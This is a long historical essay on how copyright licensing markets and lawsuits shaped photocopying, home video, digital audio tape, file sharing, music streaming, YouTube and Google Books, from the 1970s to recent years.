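The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research organisation, ran a library that photocopied journal articles for its scientists. In 1970 it filled 85,744 requests, or about 930,000 pages. A second government library, the National Library of Medicine, sent free copies to libraries around the country. Williams & Wilkins, a medical publisher in Baltimore, sued the government over eight articles and won at trial. It then offered to accept five cents for each page copied, or a fee based on the number of pages it published, according to Time's *Copying v. Copyright*. The government refused both offers. If every publisher had charged five cents a page, NIH's copying in 1970 would have cost $46,500, or about 4% of the library's budget.

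In 1973 the U.S. Court of Claims, in *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States*, reversed the trial ruling by four votes to three and held that the copying was fair use. Subscriptions to the four journals in dispute had grown between 1958 and 1969. The publisher had never studied what photocopying cost it, and its chairman relied instead on "general business common sense." The majority thought that without photocopies medical research would suffer and the publisher might earn nothing more, because scientists might take notes, wait for the library's copy or go without the article.

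The trial judge had also counted lost royalties. The majority refused to, because a publisher loses a royalty only if it had the right to charge one, and the court still had to decide whether it did.

An old bargain also counted against the publishers. In 1935 an association of book publishers made a "gentlemen's agreement" with a committee representing libraries. It let a library make one photographic copy of part of a work for a scholar who requested it in writing for research. Libraries read this as permission to copy whole articles, and publishers hardly complained until cheap copying machines arrived. By 1973 the association no longer existed, and the agreement did not bind Williams & Wilkins. The judges still treated the agreement, made when copying was slow, as evidence of what people had long considered lawful.

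The court had no power to order a licence at a fair price. It said its only choice was "thumb's up or thumb's down," and it hoped the ruling would be a "holding operation" until Congress acted. The U.S. Supreme Court divided equally in *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States* (1975), with Justice Harry Blackmun taking no part. The tie left the ruling in place but set no precedent for other courts.

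### Building a market in permissions

The 1976 copyright act gave cable companies a compulsory licence but created none for photocopying. Publishers, authors and educators agreed on guidelines for schools, which let a teacher copy a short article for a class if there was no time to ask permission. Under separate guidelines for interlibrary loan, a library could obtain five copies a year of articles a journal had published in the last five years, and needed permission for a sixth.

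Congress also urged the industries to set up a clearing house to sell other permissions. Publishers, with help from authors and corporate librarians, organised the non-profit Copyright Clearance Center, which opened on 1 January 1978, the day the act took effect. To avoid competition cases like those ASCAP had faced, its founders had each publisher set its own copying fee and print it in the journal. The center relied on users to report their copying honestly.

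Few publishers joined the Copyright Clearance Center and few users paid, according to the Center's *Creating Solutions* (2021), which includes a history by its lawyer. In 1984 the Center added an annual licence, which let a company copy from the whole catalogue for one fee. It calculated the fee from each publisher's price and an estimate of how much users copied. Some publishers set high prices to get a bigger share of the money, and in the early 1990s the Center began setting the price itself.

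The Center collected about $27 million from 1978 to the end of 1989, an average of $2.25 million a year, according to Patry's *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc* (1995). Patry had represented the publishers early in the Texaco case. Companies often told the Center that fair use already protected them, so the publishers' association looked for a test case.

### The Texaco ruling

In 1985 six journal publishers sued the oil company Texaco for photocopying their articles. Texaco had reported some copying to the Copyright Clearance Center and paid for it, but the publishers thought the reported number implausibly low for a company with 400 to 500 research scientists. To avoid searching every scientist's files, the two sides agreed to choose one scientist at random, a chemical engineer named Donald Chickering. The publishers picked eight complete articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*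 that he had on file, five of which he had never used.

Texaco lost at trial in 1992 and, by two votes to one, on appeal in 1994. Chief Judge Jon Newman found that Texaco copied articles to give each scientist a private library without buying more subscriptions. The factual nature of the articles favoured Texaco, but copying them whole counted against it.

The effect on the publishers' market was harder to judge. Without photocopying, Texaco would have bought only a few more subscriptions, and Newman thought this evidence gave neither side much support. The publishers' main loss was fees for permission to copy, which existed chiefly because publishers had set up the Center.

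Texaco objected that this reasoning was circular. Suppose a company copies an article that it would never have bought, so the publisher loses nothing. The next year the publisher joins a clearing house and asks $3 a copy. The company keeps copying as before, but the publisher now claims to lose $3 on each copy. If that counts as harm, a publisher can make a use unlawful just by putting a price on it.

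Newman accepted part of the objection. He wrote that courts should count lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed." Authors rarely sell permission to mock their work, for example, so a parody doesn't deprive them of a licence fee. But he thought it sensible to consider copying "more fair" when there is no easy way to pay for it and "less fair" when there is. He argued that this would be circular only if the existence of a licence decided the case by itself, and he treated it as one consideration among several. He also doubted that Congress would have encouraged a clearing house if it thought the fees had no legal basis.

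The Texaco majority's argument is a good answer to the main worry in Williams & Wilkins, that scientists would have to do without articles, because a working licence lets them pay and carry on copying. It explains less well how such markets form. Judge Dennis Jacobs argued in dissent that a market in photocopying licences would not take hold unless courts first rejected the fair use defence, yet the majority was relying on that market to reject it.

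Newman also noted that Texaco itself appeared to have been paying royalties to the Center. A firm that buys a licence to avoid trouble can therefore help prove that other firms owe money. When the Center later sought contracts with federal agencies, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the agencies, in *Memorandum for the General Counsel* (1999), to exclude already lawful copying from any licence.

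Newman limited the ruling to systematic copying by an institution and did not decide whether a professor or independent scientist could copy the same articles. Texaco asked the Supreme Court to hear the case but settled in 1995 and agreed to take the annual licence for several years. The Court therefore never decided whether a new licensing market can count against fair use, a question that judges now face in cases about AI training.

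In 1996 another appeals court used similar reasoning against a shop that sold students bound sets of photocopied readings. Judge Nelson (1996) wrote the majority opinion in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services*, which was decided eight to five. By about 2020 more than 50,000 organisations held the Center's annual licence. The Center credits the Texaco ruling for this, though the licence's simpler pricing and the later addition of email and other digital copies probably helped too.

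### Five votes for the video recorder

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in the United States in 1975, and Universal and Disney sued the next year. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, they argued that Sony was liable for its customers' infringements because it had made and sold the machines for recording broadcasts. They asked for damages and a ban on sales.

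Sony won at trial, but in 1981 an appeals court ruled for the studios and suggested that a continuing royalty might be a better remedy than a ban. Some members of Congress then introduced bills to legalise home taping, while others proposed a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. In 1982 Jack Valenti, head of the studios' association, told a House committee that the video recorder was to film producers what the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home. Congress passed none of the bills, and in January 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four.

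Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, first considered when a manufacturer is liable for what its customers do. He borrowed a rule from patent law that lets a firm sell an ordinary product with lawful uses even if some buyers misuse it. A manufacturer was therefore not liable for selling video recorders as long as they were "capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

The main use was time-shifting, or taping a programme to watch once at a more convenient time. Some copyright owners did not object, including Fred Rogers, who made a popular children's programme, and Universal and Disney had no right to refuse on their behalf. Stevens also held that time-shifting was fair use even when the owner objected, because it was private and non-commercial, the programmes were free to watch anyway, and the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them.

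Blackmun argued in dissent that people who bought recorders and blank tapes had shown they would pay to watch when they liked, so the studios were losing a potential market. Newman reasoned similarly in the Texaco case ten years later, but by then publishers had a body that could collect the money, whereas the studios had had no practical way to charge viewers for each recording.

Picker considers the majority's test far too weak because it ignores how much infringement a product causes. A machine could pass even if most of its owners used it unlawfully. In a later article, *Copyright and Technology*, Picker (2013) notes one advantage for entrants, which is that a firm that meets such a standard needs no permission to enter the market. A statutory licence usually depends on political dealing between the industries, and its price tends to reflect what the works are worth.

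### What the studios earned from the machine

By the late 1980s the studios were earning more from home video than from American cinemas, which they had not foreseen when they asked for a ban on recorders. Most of the money came from selling and renting prerecorded tapes, while the ruling concerned people taping broadcasts at home. Their video income shows that a ban would have been a mistake for them, but a small royalty on each recorder would probably not have prevented that success.

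Copyright also gave the studios no power to stop a shop from renting out a tape it had bought, or to collect a share of each rental. Picker explains that a high purchase price leads people to share tapes through rental shops, while a low one leads them to buy their own. The studios used both pricing strategies, selling many new films to rental shops at high prices and some popular titles cheaply to the public. They could also negotiate contracts for a share of the rental income. A study that Picker cites found that such contracts raised revenue compared with selling the tapes outright.

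Rental threatened record companies more than film studios because people play music repeatedly, whereas most adults watch a film only once or twice. In the early 1980s some shops rented out records and sold blank tapes to copy them on. One slogan was "Never, ever buy another record." In October 1984, nine months after the Sony ruling, Congress banned the commercial rental of records without the copyright owners' permission.

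### The digital tape bargain

Copying an ordinary cassette adds hiss each time. Digital audio tape (DAT) stores sound as numbers, as a CD does, so a copy of a copy can sound the same as the original. Sony and other Japanese companies began selling DAT recorders in Japan in 1987. American record companies threatened to sue anyone who brought them to the United States, and the major companies did not release their music on DAT.

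In 1989 manufacturers and record companies agreed to fit digital audio tape recorders with a chip that limited copying, and Sony began selling the recorders in America in 1990. The agreement paid nothing to songwriters and music publishers, who sued Sony within weeks of the first sales. They dropped the suit in 1991, when the industries agreed to support a law that would pay royalties to songwriters, publishers and record companies. Congress passed that law, the Audio Home Recording Act, in October 1992.

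The act required every consumer digital audio recorder to include the chip, known as the Serial Copy Management System, or an equivalent. When someone recorded a CD, the machine put a marker on the tape to show that it was a copy. Other recorders detected the marker and would not copy the tape digitally. People could still make as many tapes as they liked from their own CDs. The act also banned devices for defeating the system and exempted professional recorders.

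The manufacturer or importer paid a levy of 2% of the wholesale price of each recorder, with a minimum of $1 and usually a maximum of $8. On blank digital tapes and discs the levy was 3%. On a recorder that wholesaled for $600, 2% would be $12, so the manufacturer paid the $8 maximum. Two-thirds of the money went to a fund for recordings and one-third to a fund for songs. Of the $8, record companies received about $3.07, featured performers $2.05, and backing musicians and singers 21 cents. Music publishers and songwriters each received $1.33 as a group.

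In return, the act barred copyright suits over making or selling these recorders and blank media, or their analogue equivalents. It also barred suits against consumers who used them to copy music non-commercially. The Sony ruling had covered only the taping of television programmes, so the act gave people who taped records at home clearer protection.

Like a compulsory licence, the levy let people copy without asking copyright owners, but buyers who never copied any music paid it too. Many other countries charge similar levies for copying text. According to the Copyright Clearance Center, a 2016 survey found nearly 30 countries with levies on equipment such as copiers and scanners, though about half were still setting them up. The levies raised about €359 million in 2015, but one-off payments may have inflated that figure.

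### Did the act kill digital tape?

DAT survived in recording studios and for computer backup, but few households bought a recorder. Picker suggested in 2013 that the act "perhaps" killed the technology.

The levy can't explain DAT's failure, because DAT had already sold poorly for two years when Congress passed the act. The levy was also small. Sony's first American model sold for around $900, several times the price of a good cassette deck, and an $8 levy added less than 1% to its price. On a blank tape with a wholesale price of $5, the levy was 15 cents.

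The threat of a lawsuit is a more likely cause of DAT's weak sales. It kept DAT off the American market from 1987 to 1990, while people were replacing their records with CDs. Those who already had a CD player had little reason to buy another expensive machine, especially one with hardly any recorded music available. By 1992 Americans were buying more CDs than cassettes. Late that year two cheaper digital formats, Philips's Digital Compact Cassette and Sony's MiniDisc, arrived and split the limited demand.

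DAT went on sale in Japan in 1987 but didn't replace the cassette there, which suggests that it would have struggled in the United States even without the delay. MiniDisc later sold well in Japan with the same limits on copying, so the chip didn't prevent a cheaper and more convenient product from succeeding. The comparison is imperfect because the record companies' objections affected Japanese buyers too. Manufacturers had placated the companies by building the first DAT recorders so that they could not copy a CD digitally.

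Price and timing therefore explain more than the act does. Copyright probably contributed through the delay and the shortage of recorded tapes, both of which came before the bargain.

### The Rio and the computer

The act soon mattered less because people began copying music on computers, which it did not cover. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia launched the Rio, a portable player that held up to about an hour of music transferred from a computer. The record companies' association sued, arguing that the Rio was a digital audio recorder and was therefore subject to the chip and levy requirements.

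A federal appeals court ruled for Diamond in June 1999. The act covered only devices that could copy a "digital musical recording," which it defined as an object containing little besides sound. A CD fits that definition, but a computer's hard disk does not, because it also holds programs and other data. The Rio copied only from a hard disk, so it was not covered. Computers were not covered either, since copying music is not their primary purpose. The court accepted that this left a large loophole but concluded that Congress had intended it. It also likened the transfer of one's own files to a portable player to the time-shifting in the Sony case.

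Manufacturers could now sell music players without the chip or the levy, and file sharing began on a large scale the same year. The record companies had negotiated a limit on second-generation copies of tape just before computers made it possible to copy music without that limit. The levy never raised more than a few million dollars a year, in an industry whose American sales passed $14 billion in 1999. Tying the bargain to a particular kind of machine had made it easier to agree on, but also meant that the terms didn't apply to the machines that replaced it.

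### Was it better to refuse?

NIH and Sony won after refusing to pay, but Texaco lost after refusing to buy the annual licence. One reason is that, by the time of the Texaco ruling, companies had been able to buy photocopying licences through the Copyright Clearance Center for 16 years. No working system for paying publishers existed when NIH turned down five cents a page, and there was none for paying studios when Sony won in 1984.

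But the users also differed. NIH was a public body doing medical research, Sony's customers were watching television at home, and Texaco was trying to develop profitable products. If an oil company had been the defendant in 1973, it might have lost even without a clearing house.

Refusing also hurt Sony less than it would have hurt many entrants. No court stopped it from selling recorders during the seven years of litigation, and by 1984 about one American home in ten had one. DAT manufacturers held back their recorders from the United States because of a threatened lawsuit, so each year of dispute meant a year without sales there. The levy cost them at most a few dollars a machine, and agreeing to it was reasonable given what they knew at the time.

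Sony's refusal led to a victory that set a rule any later manufacturer could use without paying or negotiating. Diamond relied on that rule in 1999 for a product that did not exist when Sony won. The DAT bargain gave manufacturers narrower protection, because the immunity in the 1992 act covered only the devices, media and uses it listed. But if one vote had changed in 1984, the studios would have had the stronger position, and every later manufacturer of recorders would probably have had to negotiate over a royalty.

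## File sharing and licensed music services, 1998 to 2020

The Sony ruling protected a firm that sold a machine and had nothing more to do with its customers' copying. Internet companies were more exposed to lawsuits because a firm that hosted web pages kept its users' files on its own computers, and copyright owners could sue it over any that infringed. In the late 1990s telephone and internet companies asked Congress for protection from such suits, while film studios and record companies wanted stronger rights against online copying. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gave each side part of what it wanted.

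### Protection in return for takedowns

Copyright owners got a ban on breaking the digital locks that control access to their works, which went much further than the 1992 rule against defeating the chip in digital tape recorders. Service providers got a "safe harbour," or protection from damages for their users' infringements. Authors Alliance's *US Copyright Office Report on Section 512* (2020) describes the safe harbour as a compromise, because the providers had to take steps to protect copyright owners in return. For a company that hosts users' files, the main one is notice and takedown:

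1. The owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy.
2. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the user who posted it.
3. If the user objects, the host puts the copy back after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued the user.

The host must also close the accounts of repeat infringers, but it has no duty to search for infringing files. This procedure places little burden on a new company, and Picker points out that it is the same whatever the copied work is worth. The burden on owners is much heavier, because they have to send another notice each time a user reposts a song that the host has removed.

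Even without a notice, a host must act when it knows about an infringement or about facts that make one apparent. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled, in Viacom's suit against YouTube, that those facts must concern specific files. The Copyright Office thinks this reading leaves the requirement too weak, according to IPWatchdog's *Section 512 Report Suggests Fine-Tuning Knowledge and Eligibility Requirements* (2020). The Office also concluded in 2020 that hosts and copyright owners had cooperated less than Congress hoped in 1998. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Weighs in on "Unbalanced" DMCA Safe Harbor System* notes that the Office recommended adjustments rather than wholesale change.

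### What the record companies refused

Shawn Fanning, a student in Boston, released Napster in 1999. The program listed the music files on each user's computer in a central index. Other users searched the index and copied songs directly from that computer, so the music never passed through Napster's servers. CDs cost $19.23 on average that year, and record labels released few singles on CD, so someone who wanted one song usually had to buy an album.

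The labels sued Napster in December 1999, and in February 2001 a federal appeals court held that they would probably win. The court distinguished Napster from Sony, which hadn't known what customers were taping on its video recorders, because Napster knew of particular infringing files and could remove them from its index. That month Napster offered to settle for $1 billion over five years, with $150 million a year for the five major labels and $50 million a year for independents. Bertelsmann, which owned one of the five, had already lent Napster money to develop a paid service, but the other majors rejected the offer.

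Napster offered $200 million a year, about 1.4% of the industry's American sales in 1999, just after the labels had won in court. The two sides had also discussed a different arrangement, in which Napster would have made an upfront payment and then paid a monthly fee for each user (Carrier 2013, *Copyright and Innovation*). Napster's central index would have shown which songs people were copying, and therefore whom to pay.

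In March 2001 the trial judge ordered Napster to block the songs that the labels listed. In July she told it to stay offline until its filter worked perfectly, although Napster said the filter was catching more than 99%. According to the legal review site Jotwell, some of the executives Michael Carrier interviewed thought that Napster deserved to lose but that a 100% standard made any digital music business impossible. The labels still had reason to worry about the last 1%, because Napster's users had copied well over two billion files in February 2001, and a filter that missed one in a hundred could have let through more than 20 million a month. Napster never reopened its free service and went bankrupt in 2002.

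### The labels' services, their rivals and Apple

The labels opened two subscription services in late 2001. Three of the five majors and a technology company owned MusicNet, and the other two majors owned PressPlay. Peters, who worked at Warner Music at the time, recalls in *The Past is Prologue* (2025) that each label licensed its music only to the service it partly owned. A customer therefore had to join both to hear music from all five. Wu's worry about copyright owners with their own distribution business applied here, except that the labels withheld music from each other's services, even as both services were losing to free copying.

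Music publishers also caused delays. The agency that normally licensed songs for records would not license them for on-demand streaming, so Peters's team mailed thousands of individual notices under the compulsory licence, with little success. The publishers and labels agreed on bulk licensing in December 2001 but not on rates until 2008.

KaZaA, Grokster and LimeWire also offered file sharing without permission, but they had no central index like Napster's that a court could order them to filter. Some of them won in the lower courts until 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Grokster because it had encouraged its users to infringe copyright. A court shut LimeWire down in 2010, 11 years after Napster's launch. Between 2003 and 2008 the record companies also sued about 35,000 individual file sharers.

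Apple opened its iTunes store in April 2003 and sold songs for 99 cents each. The labels feared that customers would buy single songs instead of albums, and then copy them. Apple eased the fear of copying with software called FairPlay, which limited how many devices could play a song and how often a customer could burn it to a CD. The store initially worked only on Apple computers, which few people used, so the labels could treat it as a small experiment. But portable players from other companies couldn't play FairPlay songs, so customers with large collections had a good reason to stay with Apple. The copy protection that the labels had insisted on therefore strengthened Apple's position in bargaining with them. Apple phased it out for music between 2007 and 2009.

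Copy protection also created a security problem. In 2005 a researcher discovered that some Sony BMG CDs secretly installed software that hid itself on customers' computers. Virus writers soon used it to hide their own programs, and the company recalled the discs. People who bought these CDs had paid for their music and still received unwanted software, as users of unlicensed file-sharing programs often did.

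### Spotify's terms

The Swedish company Spotify started streaming music in Europe in 2008 and in the United States in 2011. Listeners could choose any song, for free with advertisements or for about $10 a month without them. The compulsory licence for internet radio does not cover services that let listeners pick the song, so Spotify needed each label's consent, and no regulator limited what a label could ask for.

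A streaming service typically puts a fixed percentage of its revenue into a pool and divides it according to how often people play each label's music. Labels also negotiated guaranteed minimums. In the panel discussion *What's Past Is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025), the lawyer Gary Greenstein described a hypothetical label with 30% of the market that demands at least 27% of the pool. If the pool is $20 million and the label's share of plays falls to 15%, it would earn $3 million by plays alone but receives $5.4 million under the guarantee. Greenstein called such clauses very common. Labels also set minimum payments for each subscriber or stream, so a service that cuts its prices does so largely at its own expense.

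The clause that matters most for new companies is the advance, which a service pays upfront and recovers from the royalties it later owes. If a label asks for $10 million, a large service that goes on to owe $50 million has only paid part of its bill early, but a small one that owes $2 million cannot recover the other $8 million and so pays five times the normal price for its music. Sony Music's 2011 contract for Spotify's American service, which became public in 2015, provided for advances of up to $42.5 million over three years.

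The major labels and a group of independents also obtained shares in Spotify, reportedly about 18% of the company. Warner sold all its shares for about $504 million in 2018, after Spotify began trading publicly. The labels' shareholding was in one respect better for competition than MusicNet and PressPlay, because the labels also licensed Spotify's rivals. Offering shares also suited Spotify when it was short of cash, provided that the labels believed in its prospects.

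In 2017 Spotify took in €4.1 billion, paid about €3 billion of it in royalties and made an operating loss of €378 million. Apple, Amazon and Google could cover the cost of their music services from other businesses. On the panel Greenstein, who now represents digital services, suggested that large guarantees and the threat of lawsuits had kept start-ups out and left streaming to a handful of companies. Howie Singer, a former Warner executive, did not think the labels had held services back that much. Neither gave figures, but the arithmetic of advances supports Greenstein, as does his point that a service licensed for one kind of streaming had to go back to the labels and pay more if it wanted, for example, to sell subscriptions through a phone company.

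### YouTube's private bargain

YouTube was able to open in 2005 without the labels' consent because its users uploaded the videos and the 1998 act protected hosts that removed infringing videos when notified. But that protection was uncertain enough to make a settlement attractive. In 2007 Viacom sued, alleging that YouTube had infringed 160,000 works. American law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work infringed deliberately, without proof of loss, so YouTube's owner, Google, faced a theoretical maximum of $24 billion in damages.

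In 2007 YouTube introduced Content ID. A copyright owner supplies a copy of a song or programme, and YouTube's software makes a digital fingerprint of it to check against every upload. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track how many people watch it, or leave it up and take a share of the advertising income. Although the law required none of this, by 2018 Google had spent more than $100 million on the system and paid owners over $3 billion through it.

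Content ID improved access, since a home video with a hit song in the background could stay online and earn the song's owner some money. It worked less well for people who quote other works, because software can recognise a clip but can't determine whether its use is fair. A reviewer could therefore lose the income from a lawful video. The reviewer could dispute the match, but the company that had claimed the video made the first decision on the dispute. Only owners with substantial catalogues could use the system, and other owners had to keep sending notices.

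Record companies complained that YouTube paid them too little, and the difference between its legal position and Spotify's helps to explain the complaint. A label that rejected Spotify's price could keep its recordings off the service. If it rejected YouTube's price, users would upload the recordings anyway, and the label would have to go back to sending takedown notices. Labels could therefore demand less from a host for the same recordings. YouTube's private bargain with the labels also set a standard that was expensive for small competitors to meet. In 2019 the European Union made large hosts responsible for infringing uploads unless they tried to obtain licences and block unlicensed works. It gave lighter duties to services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million, acknowledging that the cost could keep newcomers out.

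### Did the Napster ruling scare off investors?

In 2011 and 2012 Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms. He concluded that the Napster decision reduced innovation, discouraged negotiation, pushed file sharing underground and turned digital music into a venture capital "wasteland," according to *Carrier (2012)*, Copyright Evidence's summary of his article *Copyright and Innovation: The Untold Story*.

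His interviewees described how this happened. One had built a service that could block nearly every file the labels listed, but the RIAA, the record companies' association, insisted that it carry none of the labels' music. Another offered the labels a "blank check" and said they "just wanted us dead." Labels that granted licences sometimes asked for such large advances that the companies failed. The labels and publishers also sued Napster's investors Hummer Winblad, a venture capital firm, and Bertelsmann. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Investors Face Potential Liability for Napster's Copyright Infringement* (2004) warned that funds might be directly liable for infringement by companies they had backed, a new risk for investors used to losing no more than they had put in.

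Carrier quoted all his interviewees anonymously. Marks, the RIAA's general counsel, treats this as a serious weakness in his reply, *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*. Carrier answers that he sent all 31 people their quotations and 28 confirmed them or suggested small changes. The law review checked the other three people's quotations against recordings. These checks show that he quoted people accurately, but not that they were right about the cause, and several had run services that the labels sued. But the interviewees also included senior label executives and a former head of the RIAA, and Carrier reports that people on all sides agreed that a win for Napster would have forced a deal.

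A bigger problem is that a judge first ordered Napster to stop in July 2000, a few months after technology shares began to collapse. Total US venture capital investment fell from more than $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. Funding for digital music would have fallen sharply in those years whatever the courts had done, and interviews a decade later cannot separate the effect of the rulings from that of the crash.

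Marks uses investment figures to argue that the Grokster ruling did not have the devastating effect investors had warned of. Media and entertainment's share of venture capital rose from 4.6% before the ruling to 7.1% afterwards, and investment in the category rose by 40%, from $1.41 billion in 2004 to $1.97 billion in 2012. Carrier rightly objects that the category also includes television sets, games and sports facilities, which makes it a poor measure of investment in music start-ups. The $1 billion that Marks says went into music companies in 2011 and 2012 came after most of the decade in dispute.

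The best quantitative evidence concerns a different technology, cloud computing. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision could let customers record programmes on the company's computers without infringing copyright. The economist Josh Lerner estimated that the ruling added between $728 million and $1.3 billion to venture investment in cloud computing over the next two and a half years. Cloud computing also grew for other reasons, so the estimate depends heavily on how well Lerner allowed for them. The estimate supports the narrower claim that investors respond to copyright rulings, which Picker considers beyond dispute.

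Picker objects that Carrier doesn't say which rules should change. He thinks the length of copyright, which critics often attack, hardly mattered here, because few of Napster's young users would have wanted a service that offered only recordings more than 28 years old. In his view, the important rule was the one that determines when a company is liable for its users' copying, and he would tailor it more closely to balance copyright against innovation. Carrier replies that any flexible standard, such as a duty to take "reasonable" steps, would let the labels litigate until the start-up ran out of money. He would first change the damages available for each work and the personal liability of founders and investors. Those changes would be easier to make, and a company that lost in court would still be liable for the harm it had actually caused.

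### Who paid, and who was left

World revenue from recorded music fell from about $21 billion in 2000 to $13 billion in 2014, then rose to $29.6 billion in 2024, according to Peters. Adjusted for American inflation, the 2000 figure is about $38 billion in 2024 dollars, so the industry was still earning roughly a quarter less. Listeners did much better, because a month's access to tens of millions of songs later cost the same as half a CD had in 1999.

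Rights holders argue that enforcement made this paying market possible. Marks counted more than 500 licensed services in 2013, ten times as many as a decade earlier, and American digital revenue had grown from under $200 million to more than $4 billion in nine years. He also doubts that Napster would have paid for licences if a court had ruled that it didn't need them. Cable companies had accepted a compulsory licence after winning in court, but only under a credible threat of legislation. Marks is surely right that labels with no legal claim would have received much less.

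Critics point out that the lawsuits did not stop the decline. Revenue kept falling for 13 years after Napster lost in the appeals court and recovered only when streaming subscriptions spread. Carrier also cites surveys in which file sharers bought more music than other people, including one from Norway in which they bought ten times as much. These surveys are weak evidence because people who love music are likely to both share and buy more of it. The stronger criticism is that the labels took too long to license services. They had been discussing a monthly fee for each Napster user in about 2001, but Americans could not subscribe to Spotify until 2011. Even if enforcement was needed to make services pay, that does not show that the labels had to refuse nearly every service that offered to.

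Some of the services that disappeared were bought by the companies that had sued them. In 2000 a court ruled for Universal against MP3.com, which let people listen online to CDs they already owned. Universal's parent company bought MP3.com the next year. By 2020 Spotify had about a third of the world's music subscribers, and Apple, Amazon, Google and the Chinese company Tencent had most of the rest.

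The record business became more concentrated. Sony and Bertelsmann merged their labels in 2004, and Universal bought most of EMI's in 2012, which reduced the five majors to three. Lichtman gives their shares of digital revenue in 2022 as 33% for Universal, 23% for Sony and 17% for Warner. Those shares would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of a little over 1,900, just inside the highly concentrated range. Five equal companies sharing the same 73% would have had an HHI of about 1,070, though the real five were unequal, so their figure would have been higher.

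Falling sales gave the labels a reason to merge, so file sharing probably contributed more to their consolidation than any licence did. But the index understates the three majors' power over a new streaming service. A shop can leave out one label's CDs and still sell the others, but few people will pay $10 a month for a service that lacks a third of the music they want. Each major can therefore hold out for its own terms, as the labels have in their recent settlements with AI music companies.

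## Books, news and search engines, 2004 to 2025

A search engine depends much less on any one copyright owner than a music streaming service does on a major label. It points people to a book or a news story, usually with a short extract, and few users would notice if one publisher's pages disappeared. Authors and book publishers still sued for payment, and news publishers lobbied their legislators for it.

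### Scanning first and settling later

In 2004 Google began scanning entire books from large research libraries without asking the copyright owners. By 2011 it had scanned more than 12 million works, as Occhipinti Trigona (2011) reports in *Google's universal digital library dream is shattered*. Google gave the libraries digital copies and let anyone search the text. For books in copyright, the search showed only "snippets," a few lines around the search terms.

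The Authors Guild, which represents writers, and five large publishers sued Google in 2005, and Google replied that its scanning was fair use. The two sides announced a settlement in October 2008, before any court had ruled on that defense. Google would pay $125 million (Law360, 2011). At least $45 million would go to the copyright owners of books already scanned, at $60 for each whole book, and $34.5 million to a new Book Rights Registry. Most of the rest would go to lawyers.

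Authors and publishers would run the registry, which would trace copyright owners, record their wishes and pay them 63% of Google's income from their books, including sales of access.

The settlement would have let Google sell the full text of an out-of-print book unless the owner objected. Many such books have owners whom nobody can find, often because a publisher has closed or an author's heirs don't know they hold the rights. Ordinary licensing could not cover these "orphan works" because it requires the owner's consent. A class action binds everyone in the class who does not opt out, so even owners who had never heard of the case would have licensed their books to Google.

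This worked like the compulsory licence of 1909, except that only Google could use it, whereas the two-cent licence was open to any roll maker. After the Justice Department and groups of foreign authors and publishers objected, the parties narrowed the deal, mostly to American, British, Canadian and Australian books. Google could still keep scanning, sell access to its database and carry advertising, according to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Judge Rejects Amended Google Books Settlement* (2011).

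### Why the judge refused

In March 2011, Judge Denny Chin rejected the amended settlement in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*. Chin wrote that a digital library would benefit many people, but that this agreement "would simply go too far."

One reason was that the deal went beyond the dispute. Authors had sued Google over scanning books and showing snippets. The Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011) explains that Chin separated the part of the agreement that settled those past acts from the part that licensed a future business. Nobody had accused Google of selling whole books, so in his view a settlement of this case could not authorise it to start.

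Chin also doubted that the plaintiffs could speak for everyone the settlement would bind. Academic authors often care more about being read than about royalties, and foreign owners and people who never came forward had their own interests, as Mondaq's *Court Rejects Google Books Settlement* summarises. He thought Congress should decide what to do about unclaimed books.

He was also troubled by the settlement's effect on competition. Google would have gained a "de facto monopoly over unclaimed works," and CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2011) quotes his complaint that the deal gave it a "significant advantage over competitors" as a reward for copying without permission. A rival that had asked owners first could not have licensed the same books. It would have had to copy millions of them, be sued by a similar class and hope to settle on similar terms. Bennett Jones' *Google Books Settlement Rejection*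 adds that exclusive access to those books might have strengthened Google's hold on search, since no other search engine could have offered their contents.

Chin suggested that many of his objections would disappear if the agreement covered only owners who opted in. But Google didn't need a class action to sign up willing owners. The settlement's value came from the unclaimed books, which an opt-in deal would have excluded.

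### Winning without paying

The publishers settled privately in 2012, and the Authors Guild continued its lawsuit alone. Chin ruled in 2013 that Google's scanning was fair use. An appeals court agreed in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

Judge Pierre Leval, writing for the appeals court, found that search and snippets gave people information about a book without replacing it. Google had made the snippets hard to abuse by permanently hiding one snippet on each page and one page in every ten. The Guild's researchers tried to piece together the text of particular books but never recovered more than 16% of one.

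| | Amended settlement | Fair use ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Searching books in copyright | Free | Free |
| Reading out-of-print books | Free samples; full text for sale or by library subscription | Snippets, unless the owner allows more |
| Payment to owners | $60 a scanned book, then 63% of income | None |
| Rivals | No equivalent licence for unclaimed books | May scan for search on the same legal basis |

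Readers therefore kept the search tool but did not get the library. LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV*, written after Chin's refusal, predicted roughly this outcome. It argued that libraries had become less likely to face a monopoly seller, but that a comprehensive collection had also become less likely to exist. Chin left the problem of orphan works to Congress, which had already considered bills on it in 2006 and 2008 and passed neither.

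It is hard to say which outcome was better for readers, because nobody knows what Google would have charged. Any company could rely on the ruling, as any manufacturer could rely on the Sony ruling on video recorders, but scanning millions of books is expensive. Microsoft had given up its own book-scanning project in 2008 and did not restart it after the ruling.

### Spain's unwaivable fee

News publishers had a weaker legal claim than book publishers, because a headline with a link copies very little. They argued instead that Google and Facebook profited from their work while taking their advertising. Several countries responded with new laws.

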